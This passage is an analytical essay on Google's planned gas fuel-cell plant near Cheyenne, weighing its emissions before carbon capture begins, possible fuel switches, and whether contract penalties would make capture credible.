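The main objection to the plant is timing. Google's contract will run well into the 2040s, long after the date of its goal, and the fuel cells will probably start operating before the capture equipment does. Each year of full operation without capture would release about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That would be a noticeable addition to Google's emissions, which it reported as 11.5 million tonnes for 2024, excluding those of some suppliers.

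Google could have waited or bought other power. Its geothermal contract in Utah shows that gas isn't the only firm source available to it, but doesn't prove that another 700 MW was available near Cheyenne by 2028. Wind would need a great deal of storage, and new nuclear plants would come much later. These limits are a fair defense of the fuel cells, but by not waiting, Google put faster growth ahead of its 2030 goal.

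Supporters also point out that the cells could switch to biogas or a hydrogen blend, and Williams writes that the final fuel mix for Cheyenne is undisclosed. But low-carbon hydrogen is scarce and expensive. Without a contract for another fuel, a possible switch should count for almost nothing in an estimate of the plant's emissions.

The argument that Google is advancing capture is more persuasive. New technologies often need a customer willing to pay for the first large, expensive version. Google describes gas with capture as "a critical source of clean firm power", and is buying from Broadwing partly to help commercialize the technology. Bloom's chief executive, K.R. Sridhar, told Axios that big technology companies "will be the leaders in demonstrating carbon capture". He has a commercial interest in saying so, because Bloom sells the fuel cells, but other companies are considering capture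 too. In April, Axios' *AI surge gives carbon capture a new push* (2026) counted at least five possible US projects, including ones by ExxonMobil, Chevron and Meta.

Cheyenne is a good place to test carbon capture on fuel cells. CO2 is unusually easy to capture from the cells' exhaust, the storage wells are in the same county, and Google can absorb the cost of mistakes. If the plant captured 90% of its CO2 for several years, other owners of fuel cells could copy it. Those projects might save more emissions than the Wyoming plant, especially in countries that will keep using gas for decades.

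But the lessons would apply mainly to solid oxide cells and much less to turbines, which will burn most of the gas used for electricity, including at Cheyenne. Fuel cells are also spreading without capture. Bloom's planned plant in New Mexico is more than three times the size of the Cheyenne fuel-cell project and would release all its carbon dioxide. Unless its owner adds capture later, Bloom's success with data centers could increase emissions faster than one capture demonstration reduces them.

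Broadwing has a stated capture rate and a named storage formation, and the Cheyenne plan has neither. Google could make its promise more credible by publishing the capture rate, the start date and the penalty AEP pays for missing them. If the contract reduces AEP's income whenever the plant releases its carbon dioxide, AEP has a strong reason to make capture work for all 20 years. If it doesn't, the main financial incentive for capture is a tax credit that expires after 12 years.
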